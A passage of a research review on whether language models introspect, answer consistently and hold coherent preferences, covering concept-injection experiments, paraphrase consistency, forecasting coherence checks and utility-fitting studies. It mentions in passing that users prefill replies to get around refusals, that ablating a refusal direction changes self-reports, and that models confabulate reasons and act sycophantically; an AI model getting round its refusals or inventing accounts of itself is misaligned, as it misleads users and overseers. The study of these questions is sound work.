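In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on every trial with an injection, so the model could be reporting either the injection or the unusual state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues added a condition called "gaslight" to separate the two. The prompt begins by telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must work it into every response, but the researchers don't alter the hidden states.

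In the first test, the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection". Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on control trials and reported one on 10.9% of injection trials, which resembles the pattern in Claude. But it also reported an injection on 48.5% of the gaslight trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B made the same kind of mistake.

Singh and colleagues then added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one of the two wordings they tried, Llama 3.1 70B responded as follows.

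| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model reported some kind of interference on 78% of injection trials, compared with 34% of control trials. But when it reported interference on injection trials, it chose the right kind only 52% of the time. With the other wording, its answers were near chance and leaned towards "injection", while Qwen 3 32B mostly answered "nothing". Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not rule out introspection, and they add that passing the test would not have proved it.

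Much of this is compatible with Lindsey's claims. He suggests that the ability could come from a mechanism that detects anomalies, perhaps a narrow one. His criteria require a model to report a fact about its state, not to know what caused that state, and Singh and colleagues agree that a real self-monitor might be unable to identify the cause. A prompt that demands constant talk of gardening also fills the hidden states with representations of gardening, so "injection" may be the better answer if the only other option is to report that nothing happened.

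The injection layer could matter too. Singh and colleagues chose the layer where each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of 80. Injections that early may resemble changes to the prompt's words, so they could be harder for a model to distinguish from a strange prompt than the later injections used with Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the three-way test with injections on those Claude models, because injecting requires access to their hidden states.

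Lindsey's own comparison of injected thoughts with text gave a better result. He injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to name a word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the Claude models did both well above chance, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the text in the model's processing. The test did not require the model to explain where the thought came from.

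### Finding the components behind the report

A more direct way to answer Singh and colleagues is to trace the steps between the injection and the report. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that needs no interpretation of free text. The prompt lists ten numbered words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model answers with a number or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't draw on text it has already written.

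Their main controls used the same task with ordinary digits as labels:

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position after a concept injection | 48.3% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| "None" when nothing was injected | 96.7% | 70.0% | 93.3% |
| Right position after a random vector of equal length | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Right position after replacing the word with the concept's name | 1.0% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

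These injected vectors were three to six times as long as the hidden state they were added to, so a rule that responded only to the hidden state's length, like the thermostat rule in the previous section, should have detected them easily. Such a rule should also have detected the random vectors, which the models failed to do. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is selective about what the researchers inject. The last row suggests that the models were not just detecting a word that seemed out of place, though one odd word is a much weaker disturbance than a prompt that declares an obsession.

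The comparison with random vectors is somewhat unfair. Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that the models located best in a screening round, but they did not screen the random vectors this way. Some random vectors might also have done well after the same selection. The accuracy figures also apply only to the selected concepts, not to concepts in general.

The researchers looked for the components involved among the attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into each layer. They copied the output of selected heads from one run into another and watched how the answer changed. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, 3–4% of the total, strongly affected whether the model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped determine which position it reported.

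In one experiment, researchers set the gate heads to their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads to their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on only 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their uninjected state, the models often answered "none" even though the router heads still carried information about the location. A model can therefore fail to report an internal change that it has information about, because another component blocks that information.

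Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a related arrangement in Gemma 3 27B, using Lindsey's original question. By default, features in later layers push the model to answer no. When an injection disturbs the hidden state, features in the layers soon after the injection suppress these later features, which allows the model to answer yes. Different concepts activate different early features, but all of them act on a common set of later features. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's decision to score detection and naming separately.

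Macar and colleagues also re-examined whether the vectors simply push the model towards yes. If detection depended on how far a vector points along a single "yes" direction, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs, so a push towards yes may contribute to detection but cannot be the whole mechanism.

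### Why training matters

Lindsey told Transformer that the ability "emerged without training". Nobody had trained the Claude models to detect injections, but Macar and colleagues found that one kind of general training greatly affects this ability. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its claims were uninformative.

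Published versions of the open model OLMo from several stages of training show when this changes. After training on example replies, the model still gave many false alarms. These fell to almost zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Macar and colleagues repeated this step. After training on pairs of replies, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, whereas after training on only the better replies it was 13.5 points below. The improvement did not require any particular subject in the training data.

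Training can also suppress reports. Assistants learn to refuse some requests, and they often learn to deny having thoughts. Earlier work had found a direction in the hidden states that drives refusals. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, using a weaker injection than in their main tests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

The change may mainly have lowered the model's threshold for saying yes, rather than made it better at detecting injections. Its sensitivity (d′) was about 1.81 after the change. If the original model's true false-alarm rate was 1 in 1,000, its sensitivity was already about 1.85. A rate that low could easily produce no false alarms in a few hundred trials. Macar and colleagues similarly describe the ability as underelicited. A low rate of self-reports can result from learned denial or from a lack of information,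 and the text alone is not enough to tell which.

### What the circuits leave open

These studies make it hard to dismiss the reports as imitation or a general bias towards answering yes. They do not show that any component represents the model's state *as* its own state, which Singh and colleagues require. Zou and colleagues argue that their gate heads are evidence against a direct route from the disturbance to the answer, and therefore indirect evidence of metacognitive representation. But a smoke alarm wired through a switch also has one part that detects smoke and another that controls the siren, without monitoring anything about itself.

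They also dispute that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, noticing an internal change is introspective if the report is grounded and internal and does not simply translate the change into words. This part of the disagreement is about definitions, so more circuit diagrams won't resolve it. It could help to know whether the gate heads respond to other kinds of disturbance, which Zou and colleagues leave to future work. Singh and colleagues would also want to see the same signal affect behaviour such as hedging.

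### From injected states to ordinary ones

Models never encounter concept injection in training or normal use. The detection mechanism seems to respond to a mismatch between the hidden state and its context, and an ordinary state has no such mismatch. When a model is unsure about an obscure treaty, it is in the state that the question should produce, so an anomaly detector would not flag it. A model's success or failure at detecting injections is therefore weak evidence about whether its statement "I am not sure about this" is introspective.

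Detection also depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. Macar and colleagues likewise found fewer detections and more false alarms when they left out the explanation, which models don't get in ordinary conversation.

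Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to normal use, because users can sometimes write the start of a model's reply, often to get around its refusals. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the filled-in reply did not have this effect.

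The model therefore seems to check the word against its earlier hidden states as well as the text. Recognising words that someone else has put into its reply is useful, so training could plausibly have encouraged this ability. The most effective layer also differed from the one in the main experiment, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms. Evidence for one kind of introspection may then be only weak evidence for another.

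Researchers can also plant a state through training, which is how a model normally acquires its dispositions. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) returned to the fictional characters with random preferences and trained Qwen3-32B on their choices. The model evidently learned to act on the preferences long before it could describe them. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of .82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only .25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

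The researchers then asked whether the choices and the reports relied on the same internal components. They trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, building one model in each pair from the early version and the other from the late version. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged .34 in the models that reported accurately and .08 in those that reported inaccurately.

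This suggests that accurate reports tend to share a cause with the behaviour they describe. It also gives evidence about grounding that doesn't depend on understanding the report. But the groups' scores overlap. If the scores were normally distributed, a random accurate reporter would score higher than a random inaccurate one only about 82% of the time, so the measure can't certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with a low score might be a correct confabulator, one whose reports are true for unrelated reasons. All the accurate reporters in this comparison were also built on the later version, so the extra training could explain some of the difference.

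Planted preferences last across conversations, but a user who asks how a model is feeling is asking about a passing state. The closest evidence on passing states still comes from experiments that steered models' affective ratings, in which steering that stopped before the question had little effect on most ratings. A better test would keep the injected changes within the range that hidden states reach in normal use. Researchers could measure how much a model's internal signal of doubt varies across ordinary treaty questions, then shift it by no more than that and see whether the model says "I am not sure about this" more often. If it did, they would still need to check that use of the phrase varies with the same signal when nobody has shifted it.

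## Consistency of answers across wordings and repetitions

Consistency is one of the easiest properties to measure from text because it only requires asking a model a question again, whereas shifting a model's internal signal of doubt requires access to its hidden states. Researchers often infer more than consistency from repeated answers, for example that the model knows the fact or has a settled view of itself.

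Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the year of a minor treaty. The evaluator can ask ten times in the same words, or once in each of ten wordings, and count how often the answers agree. A third method is to ask a related question and check whether the answers are logically compatible. A model that dates the treaty to 1842 should not also say that it came after 1850. If the model gives probabilities, the evaluator can check whether they follow the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to one.

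For repetitions and paraphrases, a common score is pairwise agreement:

A = (pairs of answers that agree) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of answers, and the denominator is the number of pairs they form. If five wordings produce 1842 three times and 1844 twice, there are ten pairs. In three of them both answers are 1842, and in one both are 1844, so A is 4/10, or 0.4.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied this score to paraphrases. They used BERT and similar models, which fill in blanks and predate today's chatbots. To be consistent, a model had to complete sentences such as "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" with the same network. The best model gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs, even though it chose from a list of candidates. Depending on the phrasing, it gave Adriaan Pauw's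 birthplace as Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg.

### Three causes of disagreement

Disagreement can come from random sampling, from sensitivity to wording, or from a change in what the model represents. Suppose a model's hidden states always give "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. The chance that two sampled answers disagree is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

So 42% of pairs disagree, although the model computes the same probabilities every time.

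Now suppose another model always answers yes to 70% of the possible wordings and always answers no to the rest. Two answers to randomly chosen wordings also disagree 42% of the time. The evaluator can tell these models apart by sampling each wording repeatedly. If p_w is the probability of a yes for wording w, and p̄ is its average over all wordings, then

2p̄(1 − p̄) = average of 2p_w(1 − p_w) + 2 Var(p_w)

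The left side is the total rate of disagreement. On the right, the average is the disagreement among answers to the same wording, and the variance term is the disagreement added by differences between wordings. The total of 0.42 comes entirely from sampling in one model and entirely from wording in the other. This test requires only text, with enough samples of each wording.

Many studies avoid sampling by always taking the highest-scoring token. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families. A language model paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, and automatic checks discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result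 across the paraphrases, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Average accuracy doesn't show these differences because questions a model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong.

Part of this instability comes from the scoring, which sorts factual answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Two different wrong answers therefore count as a match, while a wrong answer and a refusal count as a mismatch. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, but it answered only 9.1% correctly in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote. Changes to or from a correct answer can therefore explain at most 15.9 points of the mismatch rate. At least 5.9 points must come from switches between answering wrongly and not answering.

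Always choosing the most probable token can also exaggerate the effect of wording. If "yes" has a probability of 0.51 under one wording of a yes-or-no question and 0.49 under another, the model will always answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Sampling many answers would show nearly the same rate of "yes" for both.

The third cause is harder to identify from text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. With φ(q, a) as the probe's score for answer a to question q, they calculated

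margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

over a set of questions. A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual. They then gave Gemma a published conversation about a chatbot's consciousness, presented as though Gemma had taken part in it. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. For questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative. Someone who asked that question before and after the conversation might get different answers that neither sampling nor the question's wording explains.

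The reversal does not prove that the model's beliefs changed. An earlier version of the probe also reversed when the model was told that it was "opposite day", which suggests that the probe tracked the answer expected in context rather than the truth. Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe to withstand that prompt, and the reversals in conversation remained. The probe could still have stopped measuring factuality for this one subject. People also disagree about which answers about consciousness are true, though a conversation in which the model comes to call itself a god had a similar effect on less ambiguous questions. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adopting a role that the conversation suggests. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

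An observer without access to hidden states can ask the same question in a new conversation and at the end of a long one, sampling each many times. A difference in how often each answer appears shows that the context affects the output, but not whether it changed the model's internal representation of the answer or only the threshold at which that representation produces a given output.

### Repeated questions about the self

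In *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, Prestes (2026) measured how consistently models describe themselves. He wrote 21 prompts about identity, consciousness, memory, agency, embodiment, morality and introspection, and gave them to five open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each of three temperatures, in separate conversations.

Ten answers form 45 pairs. For each pair, one program measured how similar the answers were in meaning by comparing numerical summaries of the two texts, and another checked whether the answers contradicted each other.

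| | Contradictory pairs at temperature 0.2 | at 0.7 | at 1.0 | Similarity at 0.2 | at 0.7 | at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 15% | 19% | 20% | .71 | .57 | .52 |
| Mistral | 13% | 21% | 23% | .82 | .70 | .70 |
| OpenChat | 29% | 31% | 29% | .72 | .53 | .53 |
| StableLM | 16% | 9% | 8% | .85 | .72 | .69 |
| TinyLlama | 19% | 32% | 34% | .65 | .45 | .42 |

The wording varied, but certain themes recurred, such as disclaimers about lacking consciousness and speculation about what the model would be like if it were conscious. The factual claims were less stable. One answer might describe the model as only a program and another might describe the same model as self-aware, and answers from OpenChat and TinyLlama often gave the model an invented biography.

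Averaged over the five models at a temperature of 0.7, answers contradicted each other in 36% of pairs about embodiment, 27% about memory and 26% about identity. The rates for agency, morality and introspection were between 13% and 17%. (Prestes's text names consciousness, agency and introspection as especially prone to contradiction, but his published figures do not support this for agency and introspection.)

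Contradictions can reveal errors even when the evaluator doesn't know the truth, because at least one answer in each contradictory pair must be false. If the program classified the pairs correctly, a contradiction rate of 36% means that at least 18% of the answers about embodiment were false.

Unusually, StableLM's answers became both less similar and less contradictory as the temperature rose, and Prestes found that it still switched between personas. Contradictions may have decreased because answers about different things have fewer opportunities to contradict each other. A low contradiction rate alone therefore does not show that a model's self-description is stable.

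Prestes also had ten people rate the consistency of 80 pairs of self-descriptions. Their ratings had a rank correlation of −.71 with the program's contradiction scores, but only .08 with similarity of meaning and .07 with overlap of wording. These last two correlations are low because contradictory statements can be very similar. "I remember our conversations" and "I do not remember our conversations", for example, share a subject and nearly all their words. Many studies use similarity because it is easy to compute, but on this evidence it mostly measures whether the model stays on topic.

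Prestes tested only small models and cut replies off after 100 tokens. He chose the rated pairs to include clearly consistent and clearly inconsistent examples, which probably raised the correlation between the ratings and the contradiction scores. He repeated each prompt word for word, so the results do not show how much self-descriptions depend on wording. He also asked no comparable questions about other subjects, so it is impossible to tell whether these models are unusually unstable about themselves or would contradict themselves as often on other subjects.

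### Probabilities that should fit together

When a model states probabilities, an evaluator can measure how inconsistent it is, not only whether it contradicts itself. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied this to predictions, where the true answer may not arrive for years. They used ten rules, including

F(P) + F(not P) = 1

F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q)

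where F is the model's forecast. They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If the model gives a claim the probability p and its negation the probability q, the violation is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The violation is zero when p and q sum to one. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a violation of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing the check. They tolerate smaller violations because any forecaster varies a little between runs. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also sum to ten points away from 100%, but their violation is 0.057 because a bookmaker loses more from errors near certainty.

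OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of question pairs from prediction markets and 52% of pairs based on news articles. It failed checks that only paraphrased a question about as often, at 56% and 53%. Sampling and wording may therefore explain most of the negation failures, rather than an inability to understand negation. Repeating questions word for word would show how much sampling contributed.

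Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, more consistent ones were generally more accurate, but the strength of this association depended on the rule. For the rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between violations and forecasting error was .92 on the market questions and .71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were .60 and −.36. They note that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. They also adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit its forecasts on related questions. This reduced violations of the rules used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy.

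### Consistency without knowledge

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Block's lookup machine could be just as consistent on factual questions if its programmers stored one answer for all wordings of each question. Elazar and colleagues tested a simple program that always gives the most common answer for a type of fact, such as the most common birthplace. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

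Training a model to be more consistent can make it less accurate. When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT to give matching answers to paraphrases and left out its ordinary training task, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. When they included the ordinary task, both improved slightly. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without an accuracy score.

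Many self-descriptions can't be scored for accuracy because there is no known correct answer to compare them with. An evaluator can instead check whether the description changes when the model changes. For example, if developers fine-tune a model to take more risks and it still describes itself as cautious however the question is worded, its consistency probably comes from a learned phrase.

### Stable beliefs and unstable answers

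Inconsistent answers do not rule out a stable belief. A model might represent an event as 70% likely and answer yes in 70% of samples. Two of its answers would then disagree 42% of the time, yet it might say 70% every time it was asked for a probability. An evaluator who wants to measure the belief should ask for the probability, bearing in mind that models give some numbers disproportionately often.

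Some researchers treat inconsistency as a sign of hidden knowledge. *Hallucination-R1* uses a model's failures on paraphrased questions as a practical signal of "latent factual instability", on the grounds that a model that answers the original question correctly may know the fact.

 In the same way, Faghih and colleagues count a correct answer to at least one wording as evidence that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. Guessing could produce the same pattern. If a model has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly on each wording, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight wordings is

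1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) is somewhat more convincing because it requires the original answer to be correct, but that answer could be a lucky guess too. It would be more convincing still if the correct answer appeared more often across wordings than any single wrong answer.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked inside 16 open models to see whether the same fact has the same internal representation each time. They asked about 4,411 facts and mathematical problems in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages, and recorded the hidden state just before each answer. Translating a question moves the hidden states for all facts in a similar way, so they first removed such shared shifts. They scored what remained as

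stability = 1 / (1 + D)

where D is how far the state for one fact moves from its position for the original question, divided by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. A stability of .5 means that the state has moved as far as the distance to another fact.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the average stability for factual questions was .407, which implies an average D of at least 1.4. The model still answered 81% of these questions correctly, so much of the movement must be irrelevant to the answer. The last step of the computation allows this. If u is the final hidden state, and each token j has output weights w_j and a constant b_j, the model's top token is y whenever

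w_y · u + b_y ≥ w_j · u + b_j, for every other token j

Every hidden state in a region satisfies this condition and produces the same token, so the same correct answer can come from quite different states. Elazar and colleagues had found a compatible result in BERT, where hidden states clustered more by sentence pattern than by subject. In most of the models, this clustering had almost no correlation with consistency.

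Correct answers with unstable representations were still more likely to fail when the question was asked differently. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form, those with high stability had an accuracy of 83.8% on types of variation that Shi and colleagues had left out when measuring stability, compared with 66.3% for those with low stability. But Shi and colleagues point out that a stable representation can also support a wrong answer. Larger models were also not always more stable. From the 14-billion to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% while average stability fell from .545 to .480.

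Comparisons between models also depend on how researchers measure stability. Shi and colleagues first ranked models using hidden states transformed with the Jacobian lens. When they used the raw states instead, the new ranking correlated only .47 with the original.

The measure also adds little to predictions based on outputs alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor using output features separated later failures from later successes with an AUC of .715. Adding the stability score raised this to .717, and adding a second score, for how well the distances among related facts keep their order, raised it to .733.

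## Coherence of preferences and agreement between stated values and choices

A question about preferences, such as whether a model would rather receive a kayak or a horse, has no correct answer. Researchers who want to know whether a model has values therefore check whether its choices are consistent with each other and with what the model says elsewhere.

### From choices to a utility function

The usual method is forced choice. The prompt describes two outcomes, A and B, asks which the model would prefer, and allows only a letter as the answer. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold for a finite set of outcomes, a utility function U can give each outcome a number so that

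U(x) > U(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y

A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has a preference cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the options can reproduce its choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They generally asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers. Because the answers were not always unanimous, they fitted a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with variance σ²:

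P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −1, and each have a variance of 0.5. Then the language model should choose x over y and y over z 84% of the time each, and x over z about 98% of the time. If it usually chose z over x instead, no set of means could fit all three results, so a good fit is evidence of coherence.

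Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better, and that the probability of a cycle among three outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) fell below 1% in the largest. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models choose more decisively, which may explain some of the fall in cycles. More decisive choices would reduce cycles even if the underlying order were no more coherent. For example, a model that is indifferent among all outcomes has a valid utility function, which assigns every outcome the same number, but single answers sampled from it would form cycles a quarter of the time.

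In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, typing errors, different option labels and rewordings of the question. When a model had no clear preference, it often picked the same letter even when the two options were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because treating such pairs as 50–50 improved the fit. But a habit of writing "A" when the model has no preference would produce the same improvement.

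### When the format changes the preference

Mazeika and colleagues varied much of the wording but always required a choice between two options. One of their best-known results came from questions about saving lives in different countries. They fitted a curve to GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time, so all the countries received the same score.

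This does not settle which format is better. Forcing a choice can reveal a weak preference that a neutral answer would hide, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked directly. The neutral answer could also be a product of training. Varying the number of lives on each side would be more informative. If GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, it should save two Japanese people over ten Americans even when it can choose "No preference".

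Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 opinion questions with ordered answers, for example from "very important" to "not at all important". On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. An evaluator could therefore easily mistake a format effect for a cultural leaning.

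In another test, models compared job application letters written to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed the average rating on three of the six cultural dimensions. The stability that Mazeika and colleagues found may therefore hold only for one type of question. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, but they do not claim that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

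### Improving one of the options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) kept the forced choice but changed the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A after A gets better, except in unusual cases. Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes does not test this.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. In an invented example, a ladder might run from a kayak that leaks badly to one of superb quality. They used GPT-5.5 to check that the steps were in order and that only the intended property changed. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

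Each step then competed against the same 30 comparison statements, 20 times per pair, with each option first in half of the trials. Every ladder and comparison statement thus gave a curve of seven win rates, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

where p₁ is the win rate of the worst step and p₇ that of the best. Suppose the steps win 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 of their 20 trials. The win rates are .10, .20, .35, .50, .65, .75 and .90, and the curve passes because they never fall. If the fifth step wins 9 trials instead of 13, its win rate is .45. This is lower than the fourth step's .50, so the whole curve fails.

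For the three GPT-5.4 models, the table shows the share of curves that passed and the share in which the Jonckheere–Terpstra test found an ordered trend.

| | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

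Reasoning raised the pass rate at every size, and Nano with reasoning did better than either larger model without it. Larger models did not always do better, since Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models, passed on 60.0% of curves without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge with scale. They speculate that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the smaller model more coherent.

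When choosing between two steps from the same ladder, the GPT-5.4 models picked the better one at least 95.8% of the time. The failures appeared when they chose between a step and another statement. For example, a model might prefer step five to step four, step four to a comparison statement, and that statement to step five, which is a cycle.

### Are small dips incoherence?

A single small dip makes a curve fail, so some failures could reflect noise rather than incoherence. Ajayi and colleagues address this with three further measures. The first is the share of a curve's variation explained by the closest curve that never changes direction. In the failing example, this closest curve replaces both .50 and .45 with .475 and explains 99.7% of the variation. The average across all 16 model configurations was 93.2%. The second, the trend test, was significant for 77.2% of curves.

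For the third, they used the step number and the comparison statement to predict held-out choices. The average AUC was .918, compared with .664 after they shuffled the step numbers. They conclude that models respond to the steps but do not preserve the full order.

These results show that the models responded systematically to the ladders, but not that the dips were large. A curve with only small dips would also score high on the first measure. So would a curve that fell steadily, because the measure accepts either direction. Counting only reversals too large to attribute to sampling would answer the objection better. Ajayi and colleagues define such a count but do not report it in their results tables.

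Preferences can fail the test even if they fit Mazeika and colleagues' formula perfectly. Suppose a comparison statement has a mean utility of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Step four has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and step five has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 1.5. The model then chooses step four over the comparison statement in 84% of trials, but step five in only 78%, so the curve fails the test even though the mean utilities are in the right order.

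The size of a dip is also hard to interpret. Ajayi and colleagues report using a temperature of 0, where a slight change in the token scores can reverse the answer in all ten repetitions of a prompt.

The test is also lenient because a flat curve passes. A model that rejected all seven kayaks in favour of ending a war would score 0 at every step, which is coherent but shows little about how it values kayaks. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the lowest rate of significant trends (58.0%), and its average curve was nearly flat. Reasoning also made significant trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so flatter curves may explain part of their improvement.

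The pass rates are therefore a poor estimate of what share of a model's preferences are coherent. The method still has an advantage over fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes, because it tests a prediction about new ones.

### Values in short and long answers

A model that chooses coherently between two options may express different priorities when it writes at length. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared short and long answers from five small models, each before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards responses that people prefer. They mainly used 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Doing so expresses values such as honesty and courage, while keeping it secret expresses privacy and independence.

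For the short answers, the models chose an action. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and rated the values with an algorithm designed to rank players of online games. For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, putting those for their preferred values first. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument. The score for a value v was

w(v) = −average of (position of the first argument for v / number of arguments)

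If privacy first appears in the second of five arguments, that response contributes −0.4.

The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, and alignment training modestly improved their agreement. Length also mattered among the long answers, since rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than with rankings from 5.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measurements. The two scores differ in method as well as length, and errors in either lower their correlation. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations that each measure has with a repetition of itself, the highest correlation to expect between them is

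√(r₁ × r₂)

If the two measures had reliabilities of .6 and .5, identical underlying priorities would produce a correlation of only about .55. Nair and Wang found that repeated long answers from the same model did not always agree well, particularly before alignment training. A weak correlation is still a good reason not to predict a model's essays from its multiple-choice answers.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

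*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models behave as their questionnaire answers suggest. Twelve models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed standard questionnaires about personality and self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk-taking task, for example, the models decided how many of 32 cards to turn over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In the sycophancy task, they answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

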